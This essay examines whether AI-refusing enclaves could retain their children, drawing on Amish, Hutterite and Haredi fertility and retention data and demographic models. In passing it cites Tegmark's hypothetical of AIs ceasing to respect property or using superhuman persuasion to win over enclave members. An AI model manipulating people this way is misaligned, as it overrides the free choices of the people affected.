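# Could Low-Technology Communities Keep Their Children Beside an AI Society?

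## The question and the communities that give evidence on it

A few religious communities live apart from the society around them, follow their own rules and limit the technology they use. The best known are the Amish of North America, who travel by horse and buggy. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect that people who object to AI will want to live similarly in a world where AI systems do most of the work and governing, and where people are far richer, healthier and longer-lived than today. Below, *AI society* means such a world, and *enclave* means a community that keeps apart from it and limits its own technology.

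An enclave of a few thousand families that has refused AI could end without anyone harming it, if too many of its children left. Even if the families own their land, nobody attacks them, and their schools teach what the parents want, any eighteen-year-old could leave for the AI society outside. There they could have a home, an income without a job, treatment for illnesses that still kill people in the enclave, and perhaps several extra decades of life. The founders knew all this and turned it down, but each of their children, and later each grandchild, would have to make that decision too.

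An enclave could have legal protection and military safety and still fail this test. A treaty can stop outsiders from taking the land, but it doesn't affect whether a young woman living there wants to marry and raise children in the same place. Safety can even make young people more likely to leave. The Amish and the Hutterites, another communal group, descend from the Anabaptists, a sixteenth-century Protestant movement that baptised adults and rejected infant baptism. Authorities executed as many as 2,500 Anabaptists in the movement's first century, and Elizabethtown College's *Anabaptists* traces a "countercultural ethic of separatism" to that persecution. This judgement covers only groups that survived, and persecution may well have destroyed others. Still, a young man in an enclave beside an AI society might have less reason to stay than a young Anabaptist had in 1550, because the outsiders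 he sees might be offering to cure his mother's cancer, whereas the Anabaptist saw people who had drowned his relatives.

### Who has imagined such enclaves

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes two versions of this situation. In one, many superintelligent AIs share the Earth with humans under a system that protects only private property. Groups of people have set up human-only zones, where they ban machines with human-level intelligence or above, technologically enhanced bodies, and the sale of property to non-humans. The residents do well by present standards, with little poverty and cures for most of today's diseases. But the ratio of the neighboring AIs' wealth to theirs is much larger than the ratio of Bill Gates's wealth to a homeless beggar's. Tegmark compares the residents to the Amish, whose standard of living is at least as good as it was in old times.

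Tegmark also doubts that the zones would last. The AIs might stop respecting property, or might persuade people to sell. Even a convinced opponent of the technology could want to sell some land to save a sick child or to gain immortality. Low birth rates might empty the zones over a few thousand years without any interference. Departures could empty them faster, since a parent who would sell land to save a child could also take the child across the border.

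Tegmark's other version comes closer to the case at issue. A single benevolent AI rules the world and divides it into sectors, among them a traditional sector where people grow their own food and several pious sectors with strict religious rules. Wherever children are born, the AI gives them a basic education, which includes the fact that they are free to visit other sectors and move there. So the ruler that guarantees the enclave also guarantees that its children know the way out. One feature makes this version easier than it might be: the AI repairs human bodies in every sector, so nobody has to leave in order to get well. An enclave that refused such medicine would have no such relief. (Tegmark has a third use for the Amish, which Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises as "reversion": the whole world returns to a pre-technological life. In that case there is no richer society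 to leave for, and the problem disappears.)

Others have made shorter forecasts. Avi Bar-Zeev (2026), who has worked on spatial computing for thirty years, expects people to divide into those who embrace AI fully, those who adopt it late and pragmatically, and those who reject it completely. Bar-Zeev thinks people who reject it may lose access even to ordinary shopping and may come to see modern civilisation much as the Amish do. Bar-Zeev also fears a permanent, caste-like split if either the enthusiasts or the refusers outnumber the pragmatists. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024), who heads the AI company Anthropic, raised a related worry that people might opt out of technologies that would improve their decisions, fall further and further behind, and end up as an underclass.

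Both forecasts depend on the refusers' children also refusing, since the split would not last otherwise, but neither passage argues that they will. A widening gap might make children more likely to leave, because they would gain more by leaving, or more likely to stay, if children from the enclave grow up less and less able to use what the outside offers.

The economist Robin Hanson reaches a very different forecast by starting from birth rates. In *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he expects one or more Amish-like cultures to take over the world by outbreeding everybody else, though he grants that only a few groups in recent centuries have become insular enough to do it. He is more doubtful in another post, *The Insular Fertile Future*, because a big fraction of the young leave groups such as the Amish, the Mormons and Orthodox Jews, so it is not obvious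 that these groups can keep growing for long. Whether such groups die out or take over depends in large part on the share of children who stay.

### Assumptions and terms

Three assumptions define the case. The first is that the border is open, and every adult knows they may leave at any time. An enclave that locked its gates would be keeping its young people by force.

The AI society welcomes people who leave the low-technology communities, but does not recruit them. It gives them a place to live and enough to live on, and does not hold their upbringing against them. Anything they lose by leaving is something they had at home, such as family ties, property, standing or the usefulness of skills they learned there. Keeping children would be harder if AIs with the superhuman powers of persuasion that Tegmark describes set out to win them over.

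The enclave may also choose its technology, accepting antibiotics, for example, while refusing AI tutors. The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI* calls this kind of deliberate choice "Amistics", a word borrowed from the novelist Neal Stephenson. The Amish choose in this way. Elizabethtown College's *Technology* explains that they do not think technology is evil in itself. They reject television because they fear that mass media would bring in foreign values, and they refuse to own cars because cars would pull the community apart. But they buy gas grills and shop tools, run fans and cash registers off batteries, and hire outsiders to drive them. Choosing its technology helps an enclave because each device it accepts makes life there less hard compared with life outside, but it is a risk if the device also brings in outside influences.

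Measuring whether an enclave lasts takes some vocabulary from demography. Suppose that in a certain year every 100 women in the enclave aged 20 to 24 have 30 babies between them, every 100 aged 25 to 29 have 35, every 100 aged 30 to 34 have 25, and every 100 aged 35 to 39 have 10. A woman who passed through all four age groups at those rates would spend five years in each, and would have

5 × (0.30 + 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.10) = 5 children.

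That is the *total fertility rate*, the number of children a woman would have over her life at a single year's birth rates. If birth rates are falling, the young women of that year will end up with fewer than five.

A *birth cohort* is all the people born in a given span of years, followed as a group. Say that 200 children are born in the enclave between 2040 and 2044 and grow up there. In 2070 the youngest is at least 25, and 170 of them belong to the community. The *retention rate*, the share of children raised in a community who belong to it as adults, is then 85 percent. The other 30 have left, which is usually called *defection*, a term used here without blame. Following a cohort matters because the enclave's ten-year-olds have not yet decided whether to stay, and counting them as stayers would inflate the retention rate.

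Amish retention is also near 85 percent. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts the average at 85 percent or more, counting children of Amish parents as retained if they join the church as young adults. This measure slightly overstates how many stay, because it still counts someone who joins at 20 and leaves at 35.

### The Amish, the Hutterites and the Haredim

Much of the usable evidence comes from the Amish, the Hutterites and the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews. Only the Amish are low-technology in the full sense. Hutterites farm with modern machines, and Haredim live mostly in cities and use modern medicine. All three deliberately keep apart from a majority that any adult member is legally free to join. The Hutterite and Haredi records are therefore evidence on whether a separate way of life can keep its young, but much weaker evidence on whether the young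 will accept living without useful machines.

The Amish are named after Jakob Ammann, a leader among the Swiss Anabaptists who moved to Alsace. According to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Origins*, Ammann called for stricter discipline, plainer dress and the shunning of excommunicated members in 1693, and the dispute over shunning split the movement. His followers came to North America in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Elizabethtown College estimates that the Amish population, including children, grew from about 318,390 in 2017 to about 421,200 in June 2026, with nearly all of the growth coming from their own children. The estimate covers only groups that still use the horse and buggy. Children of Amish parents become members only when they are baptised and take a lifelong vow. Most do so between 18 and 22, after a few years of socialising with one another, called rumspringa. According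 to Elizabethtown College's *Religious Rituals*, people who leave before taking the vow face no formal sanction, while those who break it face excommunication and shunning. The vow includes obedience to the Ordnung, the mostly unwritten rules of the local congregation. Elizabethtown College's *Regulations* lists Old Order Amish bans on owning cars, televisions, radios and personal computers, taking electricity from public power lines, and attending high school.

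The Hutterites go back to 1528, when about 200 German-speaking Anabaptists founded a communal society in Moravia, now part of the Czech Republic, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Hutterites in Canada*. Some 1,200 of their successors reached North America in the 1870s. Only a third of them chose to live communally, while the rest took up private farms, Tittel (2026) reports in South Dakota News Watch. The colonies that grew from that third held 58,392 people in 2024, almost three quarters of them in Canada, according to the first attempt at a detailed census, described in Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*. There were 544 colonies, each typically with 75 to 150 people, and a colony that nears 150 buys land and divides. Members own nothing privately. They cannot marry until they become full members by baptism, usually between 18 and 25 at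 the South Dakota colony that Tittel visited. Their limits on technology apply mainly to media. Peaceful Societies, a university website, describes a colony that has long forbidden radio and television and has put blocking software on its school computers, yet whose farm president works on an iPhone. Hutterites restrict farm machinery very little. The Western Producer's *Hutterites* explains that they regard the failure of a colony as a break with God's will, so they adopt new farming methods quickly to survive. One colony exports its own hog-handling equipment.

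Haredi Judaism took shape in central and eastern Europe in the nineteenth century, among Jews who opposed religious reform and secular schooling. Large communities now live in Israel, the United States and Britain, but the fullest statistics are Israeli. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, name three principles of Haredi life: submission to rabbinic authority, separation in space and culture, and the primacy of Torah study for men. Haredim have no counterpart to adult baptism. A child of Haredi parents is Jewish by birth and remains Haredi by living as one, in Haredi schools, a Haredi neighbourhood and usually a Haredi marriage. Rabbis have fought television and the unfiltered internet far more than machines in general, with mixed success. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, found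 that 69 percent of Haredim use the internet regularly, against 94 percent of other Israeli Jews. About three quarters of Israel's Haredim live in twelve cities. Haredim accept modern medicine, which Cahaner and Malach count among the causes of the population's rapid growth.

The same figures suggest that the wealth gaps observed so far are small. In 2022 the average Haredi household in Israel had a gross income of 14,816 shekels a month, while other Jewish households averaged 24,466, about 1.7 times as much. Nobody has yet observed a community of this size raising children beside neighbours a thousand times richer.

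Researchers disagree even on the number of Haredim. Cahaner and Malach put it at about 1,452,350 in 2025, or 14.3 percent of Israel's population. Regev and Miletzky, who identify Haredim in government records with an algorithm that uses schooling and place of residence, estimate about 1.31 million, or 12.9 percent. The difference, about 140,000 people, is more than twice the Hutterite population of North America. Haredim have no equivalent of an Amish congregation's knowledge of whom it has baptised, so any estimate of how many of their children stay depends first on whom the researcher counts as Haredi, among both the parents and the grown children.

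## How birth rates and retention decide whether a community lasts

A community that few outsiders join keeps its size only if the children who stay at least equal their parents in number. Cory Anderson, a demographer who studies the Amish, told Penn State that their total fertility rate is 6.1 children per woman. At that rate, 100 women and 100 men would have 610 children. If all of them grew up and the usual 85 percent stayed, about 519 adults would replace the original 200, or 2.6 times as many.

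The same calculation works for any community:

growth factor = (F ÷ 2) × s × r + c

Here F is the total fertility rate, s is the share of children who survive to adulthood, r is the retention rate, and c is the number of converts per existing adult over a generation. Halving F turns children per woman into children per adult. A factor above 1 means each generation is larger than the last. With s close to 1 and hardly any converts, the Amish factor is 6.1 ÷ 2 × 0.85 = 2.59.

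*Break-even retention* is the retention rate at which the factor is exactly 1. Without converts it is 2 ÷ (F × s), or 2 ÷ F when nearly all children survive. For the Amish that is 2 ÷ 6.1, or about 33 percent, so the community would hold its size even if two thirds of its children left in every generation.

Demographers usually put the replacement level at 2.1 children per woman rather than 2. The economist Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, that this is because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls and some girls die before they can become mothers. Using 2.1 raises the Amish break-even retention rate only to 34 percent. Higher mortality raises it further. Geruso and Spears (2025), in *Childless or Child-fewer?*, cite a replacement level of 2.39 for the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh in the 2010s, against 2.09 in richer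 Kerala. An enclave with Amish birth rates and Uttar Pradesh's mortality would need to keep 39 percent of its children to break even. If it refused so much medicine that a third of its children died, it would need to keep 49 percent.

F counts only births to women inside the community, so any children a daughter has after leaving are not included. F can fall if one sex leaves more than the other, since some of those who stay will find nobody to marry. Married Amish women average 7.2 children by age 50, according to Anderson, so the fertility rate depends heavily on nearly everyone finding a spouse.

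### Checking the factor against Amish growth

To compare a factor of 2.59 with actual population counts, we need the length of a generation, which is the mother's average age over all her births. The counts of births by age in *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) give an average of about 30. The Amish marry at about 21, but women often have children into their forties. Growing 2.59-fold in 30 years means growing 3.2 percent a year and doubling in about 22 years.

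Elizabethtown College says that the Amish population doubles about every 20 years. Its estimates for 2017 and 2026 imply something close to that, with growth of 3.1 percent a year and a doubling in a little over 22 years. The college's *Population Growth* counts 200 church districts in 1951 and 3,115 in 2025, a doubling about every 19 years, although districts may have changed in size. Growth was slower between 2025 and 2026, when the population rose by about 10,245 people, or 2.5 percent. The number of districts rose 5.5 percent in the same year, so the slowdown may be noise in the estimates.

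This agreement supports the product of fertility and retention, but not each number separately, because seven children per woman and 74 percent retention would give the same factor. Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We're All Amish?* assumed that a quarter of Amish youth leave and inferred from the population's growth that women must have had 5.5 to 6.5 children. How researchers measure retention is a separate problem, but they have checked the birth rate directly.

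### How firm the Amish birth rate is

American surveys rarely identify the Amish, so Stone and colleagues looked for them in the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about three million people a year. They picked out speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch, the German dialect of most Amish homes, and also tried narrower samples, such as speakers living on farms without a telephone. They compared the results with 71 directories, covering 54,731 households, that Amish communities compile for their own use.

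Both sources give a total fertility rate of just over six, and because they have different weaknesses, the figure is probably sound. The survey can include people who left the Amish but still speak the dialect. The directories miss about a tenth of the Amish, including many of the strict Swartzentruber congregations.

It is less clear whether fertility will stay at that level. An earlier study of census records found that Amish women born in the 1950s had about six children each, and Stone and colleagues take this as a sign that fertility has changed little since. In their own data, fertility among Pennsylvania Dutch speakers rose in the late 2000s and then fell through 2021. Among speakers of Germanic languages who had no phones, it rose over the whole period.

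Stone and colleagues also looked for signs that couples were limiting their families, using an index that is near 0 where couples have children without regard to how many they already have, and between 1 and 4 where they deliberately stop or space births. On farms without phones, they found essentially no limiting, and marital fertility rates that would add up to about 11 children over a woman's childbearing years. They found modest signs of limiting in the broader group. If less strict Amish have begun to plan their families, their birth rate could fall further without anyone leaving the church.

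The Marginal Revolution essay gives another reason for doubt. In the Amish settlement of Geauga County, Ohio, women born in the first half of the twentieth century had over seven children on average, but the number fell for those born after the war, closely following the national trend. Contraceptive use and family norms had changed little, so the essay attributes the fall to the economy, since Amish farms and workshops sell to outsiders and suffer in the same recessions. The evidence comes from one settlement and some noisy survey data, but it suggests that changes in an AI society's economy could lower the birth rate of an enclave that trades with it, even if every child stayed.

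Anderson told Penn State that nobody has yet built a rigorous statistical model of why some populations kept having large families while others did not. Without one, it is hard to say what would end the high Amish birth rate, or what another community would have to copy to match it.

### What happens over ten generations

The Amish can afford to lose many children because they have so many. With smaller families the margin soon disappears:

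| Total fertility rate | Break-even retention | Growth factor at 85% retention |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | 33% | 2.59 |
| 4.3 | 47% | 1.83 |
| 2.3 | 87% | 0.98 |

The lowest rate, 2.3, is the present world average, according to the demographer Dean Spears in Clearer Thinking's *How much does global population decline matter?* (2025). A community with families of that size would shrink slightly even if it kept as large a share of its children as the Amish do. With fewer than two children per woman, it would shrink even if nobody left.

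Small differences in the factor become very large over time, because each generation multiplies the last. The next table starts with the 421,200 Amish of 2026 and applies a constant factor for ten generations, or about 300 years:

| Total fertility rate | 85% stay | 50% stay | 25% stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | 5.8 billion | 29 million | 28,000 |
| 4.3 | 175 million | 868,000 | 850 |
| 2.3 | 335,000 | 1,700 | 2 |

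The table shows how differently the same community could end up after changes that might not look fatal at the time, but none of these results is a forecast. Nearly six billion Amish could not all live on farms, and long before reaching that number they would run short of land, have fewer children or move to cities. The calculation also gives every child the same chance of leaving, although a tendency to stay may run in families.

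The effects of lower fertility and lower retention multiply. If fertility fell from 6.1 to 4.3 and retention stayed at 85 percent, each generation would be 83 percent larger than the last. If retention fell to 50 percent and fertility stayed at 6.1, each would be 53 percent larger. If both fell, each would be only 7.5 percent larger, and the community would take about ten generations to double. A further fall in either could then put it into decline.

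Birth rates and retention could easily fall together. A young woman who has come to want a career and two children may leave to get them, or she may stay and have only two children. The same outside influence could lead to either choice, and both lower the factor. An enclave that tracked only departures would miss the fall in births.

The headcount would also be slow to show a drop in retention. Half of the Amish are under about 20, according to Anderson. If retention dropped to 25 percent tomorrow, the number of young people joining the church each year would fall by more than two thirds. The total population would still keep growing for some years, because births to the many couples already married would outnumber deaths and departures. Spears cites United Nations projections that show a similar delay for the world as a whole, with average fertility reaching two in 2064 but the population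 not peaking until 2084.

A smaller community would die out sooner. With 6.1 children per woman and 25 percent retention, a community that began with 10,000 people would have about 660 left after ten generations.

### Why converts cannot fill the gap

If too many children leave, a community might replace them with outsiders. The Amish accept converts but do not look for them, and very few come. Amish America's *Study* summarises an article in *Population Studies* for which Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff tried to count everyone who had converted in roughly the past century. They searched the directories for surnames that are not typically Amish, then asked two well-informed converts to find anyone they had missed.

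They found 154 converts: 22 married couples, 64 single men and 46 single women. That equals 0.146 percent of the baptised Amish alive in 2010. They left out converts from closely related groups such as the Amish Mennonites, because their surnames are hard to tell apart, but expected there to be no more of these than the 154 they counted. Many of the 154 later left.

If Amish retention fell to 25 percent, each generation would be about 24 percent smaller than the last. To make up the loss, 24 adults would have to convert for every 100 existing adults in each generation. The actual number, averaged over several generations, is about 0.15 for every 100. Conversion would have to become about 160 times as common, or 80 times if including related groups doubled the count of converts. If instead 154 adults joined in every generation, the community would shrink to about 650 adults, at which point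 the converts would replace its losses.

An enclave beside an AI society might attract more people than the Amish do. All of its founders would be converts of a kind, and others might join later if they grew tired of life among AIs. The enclave could also make joining easier. Of the 154 converts, 24 belonged to a small network of Amish churches in Maine that hold services in English, and Anderson and Thiehoff infer that other churches could attract more people by making similar changes. But converts and their children would also have to stay. Anderson and Thiehoff expect the children of converts to be at high risk of leaving, so a community that relied on recruits would probably need a constant supply of them.

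### Will fertile, insular groups inherit the future?

Hanson bases his forecast that Amish-like groups will take over on their insularity as well as their birth rates. He argues on Overcoming Bias that fertility falls as societies get richer, and that mass media spread the norms of a world elite that admires careers more than parenthood. In his view, only groups that are both very fertile and very insular can escape these pressures. He adds in a later post that even nations, which used to have quite distinct cultures, were not insular enough to avoid converging.

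Hanson expects the world's population to fall, and the economy and the rate of innovation to fall with it. In Overcoming Bias' *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he expects this decline to start in about 40 years and last several centuries. With so little new technology appearing, groups that refuse it would lose little, so they would keep growing while everyone else declined.

But Hanson writes on Overcoming Bias that the economy will shrink "unless we achieve full AGI or end aging by then". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do what humans can do.) An AI society has met that condition. Its machines can go on inventing and producing however few children people have, so people who refuse technology give up more and more. Hanson also predicts, in *Are We A Tower of Babel?* on Overcoming Bias, that Amish-like groups will stay wary of radical life extension and human-level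 AI. In his forecast that wariness does them little harm, but beside an AI society it could lead many of their children to leave. His argument about birth rates still applies there, but these groups would not have the protection that economic decline was supposed to give them.

Others reach a similar conclusion from heredity alone. If people from large families tend to have large families, their descendants should become more common and eventually push birth rates up. Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?* describes a 2019 model of this effect that puts world fertility in 2100 at 2.21, compared with 1.82 if family size is not inherited. Hanson is suspicious of it because selection did not restore birth rates during the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome, and he sees no reason to expect it to now.

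Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, wrote a direct reply. They model two groups, one with high fertility and one with low, whose children sometimes switch. When nobody joins from the low-fertility group, the high-fertility group shrinks if

p × F < 1,

where F is now the number of daughters per woman and p is the chance that a daughter keeps her mother's way of life. This is the break-even condition again. In one of their examples, women in the fertile group have 1.2 daughters each and 80 percent of the daughters stay, which gives 0.96. Even though a quarter of the other group's daughters switch into the fertile one, the population as a whole declines, because women in the other group have only 0.33 daughters each.

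The mathematics is correct but does not imply decline for the Amish as they are now, since their product is about 2.6. The more serious part of the reply is evidence that high birth rates seldom last. Arenberg and colleagues found fertility falling in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, and in all 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, schooling and rural or urban home. In the United States, both religious and non-religious women born in the 1970s had about a fifth fewer children over their lifetimes than their counterparts born in the 1940s.

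Most of these groups are far less closed than the Amish. On Clearer Thinking, Spears, who co-wrote the study, offered the French Catholics of Quebec as a closer comparison. Michael Geruso, his co-author on the book *After the Spike*, comes from such a family. Geruso's grandmother's generation had perhaps nine siblings, while he has one brother and one child. Spears concludes that a group must keep its children and maintain a high birth rate in every generation, and he calls permanent growth by this route "a mere mathematical possibility".

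Spencer Greenberg, who was interviewing Hanson, objected that only one group in the world has to manage it. This is a good objection with respect to Hanson's forecast, because if dozens of insular groups exist and all but one dissolve, the remaining group could still grow to fill the world. But any particular enclave would be much more likely to dissolve than to be the one that remains.

A newer model supports Hanson's side. In *Composition Beats Collapse*, Galiani and Sosa (2025) let parents choose both how many children to have and how hard to work at passing on their culture. Using American and global data, they find that groups with high fertility and high retention persist, gain share and eventually make the total population grow. This result depends on retention staying high, and the data come from a world in which leaving a religious community does not add decades to a person's life.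 If an enclave beside an AI society kept fewer of its children, the same model might produce a very different result.

If an enclave's birth rate fell to its neighbours' level, the enclave should not count on a recovery. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, report that the number of children women have over their lives has not rebounded where it has fallen low. Spears told Greenberg that this number had dropped below 1.9 in 26 countries and had not returned to two in any of them.

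### Lasting and keeping a share of the world

Hanson and his critics mostly argue about who will make up the world's population, but an enclave can survive without making up a large share of it. If its growth factor is 1, it can stay the same size indefinitely, even if the society around it grows a hundredfold. It may lose political influence as its share falls, which could matter if it depends on outsiders to respect its land.

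An enclave can also be shrinking toward extinction while its share of the population grows. Suppose an enclave has a growth factor of 0.9, and the society around it, where women have an average of 1.6 children, has a factor of 0.8. After ten generations, the enclave would have about a third of its original population and the society about a ninth, so the enclave's share would have more than tripled.

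Longer lives outside would lower an enclave's share of the total population. If people in the AI society had just enough children to replace themselves but lived to 240 instead of 80, their population would eventually triple with no rise in the number of births. If the enclave kept its size and its 80-year lives, its share would fall to about a third of what it had been, even if none of its children left.

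## How many Amish and Hutterite children stay

Children growing up in Amish homes in the early 1950s were more likely to stay Amish than those born before them. In the settlements where the share of children who left fell the most, it dropped to about one in twenty. Many academics at the time expected the Amish to disappear. *Amish Stories, Images, and Identities* (Nolt, 2015) recounts that when Gertrude Enders Huntington was looking for a dissertation topic at Yale, her professors urged her to study the Amish "before they died out".

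### How researchers read retention from directories

Most figures on Amish retention come from the settlements' own directories. Each family's entry lists its children, including those who have grown up and moved out, and usually gives their status in the church. Researchers group the grown children by status and birth year to calculate a retention rate for each birth cohort without interviews.

Greksa and Korbin (2002), in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, used the 1993 directory for the settlement around Geauga County, Ohio, to estimate how many children had left the Amish. Some parents had reported that a child was no longer Amish. Other children had a local address but no directory entry of their own. Almost every Amish household has one, so Greksa and Korbin concluded that these children had left. Those two groups made up 71 percent of the people they counted as leavers.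 The other 29 percent had no entry, and their parents had not reported their status. Some were probably Amish and living in another settlement. If all of them were, the share who had left would fall from 8.3 to 5.9 percent. Missing information therefore tends to make retention look lower than it is.

Counting people too young to have decided makes retention look higher. The directory covered 3,768 children aged 18 or over. About 1,300 of them were outside the birth years Greksa and Korbin compared, nearly all because they were under 25. Fewer than 3 percent of these had left, compared with about 11 percent of people aged 25 to 65.

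The directory also does not separate people who left before baptism from those who left after it. Someone who left unbaptized at 19 and someone excommunicated at 40 both appear as not Amish. Couples who left and took small children have no entry, so the count omits those children.

### Geauga County

The Amish reached Geauga County in 1886, and by 1993 the settlement had 8,333 people in 54 congregations. Of the grown children in the directory, 83.3 percent were Amish and still lived there, 8.5 percent were Amish and lived elsewhere, and 8.3 percent had left. Men and women left at almost the same rate. The differences between birth cohorts were much larger. With men and women combined, Greksa and Korbin's counts come to:

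| Born | Age in 1993 | People | Amish in Geauga | Amish elsewhere | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–1937 | 55–65 | 181 | 51% | 17% | 31% |
| 1938–1947 | 45–55 | 467 | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| 1948–1957 | 35–45 | 785 | 75% | 14% | 11% |
| 1958–1967 | 25–35 | 1,036 | 87% | 8% | 5% |

Nearly a third of the oldest cohort had left, but only one in twenty of the youngest had. With six children per woman, a community would double in a generation at the oldest cohort's rate of leaving and almost triple at the youngest's.

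Some members of the youngest cohort may have left since 1993, but differences in age are unlikely to explain most of the fall. If every cohort left at the same pace and the older ones had just had more time, about 5 percent would leave by age 30, another 6 percent by 40, another 6 percent by 50, and another 14 percent by 60. People would be leaving fastest in their fifties, after thirty years of membership and with grown children in the church. But Greksa and Korbin note that most people who leave do so as young adults.

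The settlement's later growth also suggests that few people left in their thirties and forties. Greksa (2021), in *Population Growth and Fertility Patterns in an Old Order Amish Settlement*, counted 15,579 people at the start of 2014. The population had grown 3.0 percent a year since 1993, compared with 2.4 percent a year between 1988 and 1998. Birth rates had been falling over the long run, so heavy losses at those ages would probably have slowed the growth, unless Amish families moving in from elsewhere made up for them.

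The figure for the oldest cohort is the least reliable in the table. That cohort has only 181 people, and because the directory lists the households of 1993, their parents were presumably people who had lived into their late seventies or beyond. But the fall from 17 to 5 percent across the three younger cohorts is based on almost 2,300 people.

### Other settlements

Greksa and Korbin also gathered results from elsewhere:

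| Settlement | People studied | Share who left |
|---|---|---|
| Elkhart-LaGrange, Indiana | Born 1920–1969 | 18%, falling to 5% |
| Holmes County, Ohio | Born 1935–1944, then 1945–1954 | 23%, then 15% |
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | Born 1900–1939 | 18–24% |
| A small settlement in Illinois | Adults, 1936–1966 | 51% |

In Elkhart-LaGrange, the sociologist Thomas Meyers found that men were about twice as likely as women to leave, an imbalance that can also lower the birth rate. The Illinois figure comes from only 36 families in a settlement that had recently split into factions. Even with Amish birth rates, a settlement that small would struggle to withstand another split.

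Lancaster seems to be the exception, with no clear fall in leaving, but the data stop at children born in the 1930s, before the cohorts in which leaving fell in Geauga. *The Cultivation of the Soil as a Moral Directive* (Ericksen, Ericksen and Hostetler, 1980) used a genealogy of the descendants of Christian Fisher, born in 1757, from whom nearly all of Lancaster County's Amish descend. Of 2,138 children of Amish parents, 22 percent had left. The share was 28 percent for the earliest births and between 18 and 24 percent in every later cohort. The genealogy was published in 1957, too early to show whether Lancaster followed Geauga.

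Ericksen and colleagues also interviewed Lancaster families in 1976. Among the grown children whose mothers described them, 14 percent of those born between 1920 and 1939 had left, 11 percent of those born in the 1940s, and 3 percent of those born between 1950 and 1957. The Geauga table shows a similar pattern, but the researchers explained it differently. Ericksen and colleagues thought people became more likely to leave as they grew older, typically after they had married and started having children, while Greksa and Korbin thought later generations were more loyal. Either could produce the pattern in a single year's data, so telling them apart requires following the same people through several directories. Meyers (2022) used a series of eight directories to study changes in defection and retention in *A Demographic Profile of the Elkhart-LaGrange Old Order Amish Settlement*. Donnermeyer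 lists low attrition among baptised adults as one cause of Amish population growth, which supports Greksa and Korbin.

The Lancaster interviews probably also understate how many children leave. The researchers chose couples who were Amish when they married, so every family in the sample had kept at least one child. Greksa and Korbin cite a separate report that fewer than 10 percent of the children of 61 Lancaster women had left. The 1976 survey also covered 61 mothers and put the share just under 10 percent, so both figures probably come from the same data.

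The estimate that about 85 percent of Amish children stay, across the Amish as a whole, is based on Cory Anderson's much broader set of directories. Anderson told Penn State that even fewer people seem to have left in recent years. If the strict congregations missing from the directories keep more of their children than others do, the true average is a little higher. *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000*, an article by Holmes in The American Spectator, cites Steven Nolt's account of a case study in which retention rose from the upper 70s in the 1930s to 90 percent in 2000.

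Ericksen and colleagues report that most people who left the Amish in Lancaster joined a more progressive Amish-Mennonite church. Anderson told Penn State that people who leave tend to stay close to the Amish. A loss of 15 percent therefore includes many people who moved to a church with similar beliefs and more machines, so it is a weaker guide to how many would leave Amish life entirely.

### Why stricter groups keep more

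Retention differs widely between affiliations, the groups of Amish congregations that share one level of strictness. Petrovich (2017) explains in *More Than Forty Amish Affiliations* that the Amish have no formal organisation above the local congregation, so an affiliation exists only because congregations choose to associate. The Amish rank congregations from "low" (strict) to "high" (progressive) by their discipline, their separation from the world and the technology they allow. Researchers disagree about how to group them, with one team counting more than forty affiliations and Petrovich recognising six major ones and a few outliers. In Holmes County, Ohio, four affiliations include about 97 percent of the congregations.

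Charles Hurst and David McConnell measured Amish retention in Ohio in 2005 for their book *An Amish Paradox*. Hickey's *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* reports that the strict Andy Weaver group had kept 97 percent of its children, the Old Order 86 percent and the more progressive New Order 60 percent. Donald Kraybill's research found a similar range. MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reports that more than 94 percent of children from the most traditional families stay, compared with about half from the most progressive.

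Kraybill offers two explanations: conservative Amish tend to live in more secluded places, and their restrictions make the outside world seem distant and intimidating. Seclusion cannot explain much of the gap in Ohio, because Andy Weaver, Old Order and New Order families live in the same Holmes County settlement, near the same towns and employers. Seclusion may matter more for strict groups that have settled far from other people.

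The difference in way of life explains more. A New Order family already lives much like members of churches that allow cars, so its children can join one without changing much. Hickey adds that young people from less strict groups sometimes move to such churches with their families' tacit approval. Those who leave the strictest groups have been taught that leaving leads to hell, and they are more likely to join no church at all. Strict parents give their teenagers more freedom during rumspringa than other Amish parents do, so closer supervision doesn't explain why more of their children stay. Holmes notes that fewer people leave groups that shun more harshly, but the groups that shun most harshly are strict in other ways too, and strict demands may deter half-hearted people from joining in the first place.

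If most New Order losses happen because people can easily move to a neighbouring church, the 60 percent figure would be a poor guide to an enclave with no such church nearby. It would be a better guide to a region with several enclaves that accept different amounts of technology. There, the strictest enclave might lose members to the others while the number of people living apart from the AI society hardly changed.

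A third possibility is that strict rules do not keep children at all. Instead, parents who are drawn to the outside may join looser groups, and their children take after them. Greksa and Korbin found possible evidence of this in Geauga, where some people move to other settlements because they want stricter or looser rules. Of the families who had lost a child from the church, 47 percent also had a child in another Amish settlement, compared with 22 percent of other families. Greksa and Korbin suggest that dissatisfaction leads some people to move and others to leave the church. But a large family is more likely to have a child who moves, and more likely to have one who leaves. If moving and leaving were unrelated among families of similar size, Greksa and Korbin's counts would still give about 40 and 24 percent, so family size accounts for most of the difference.

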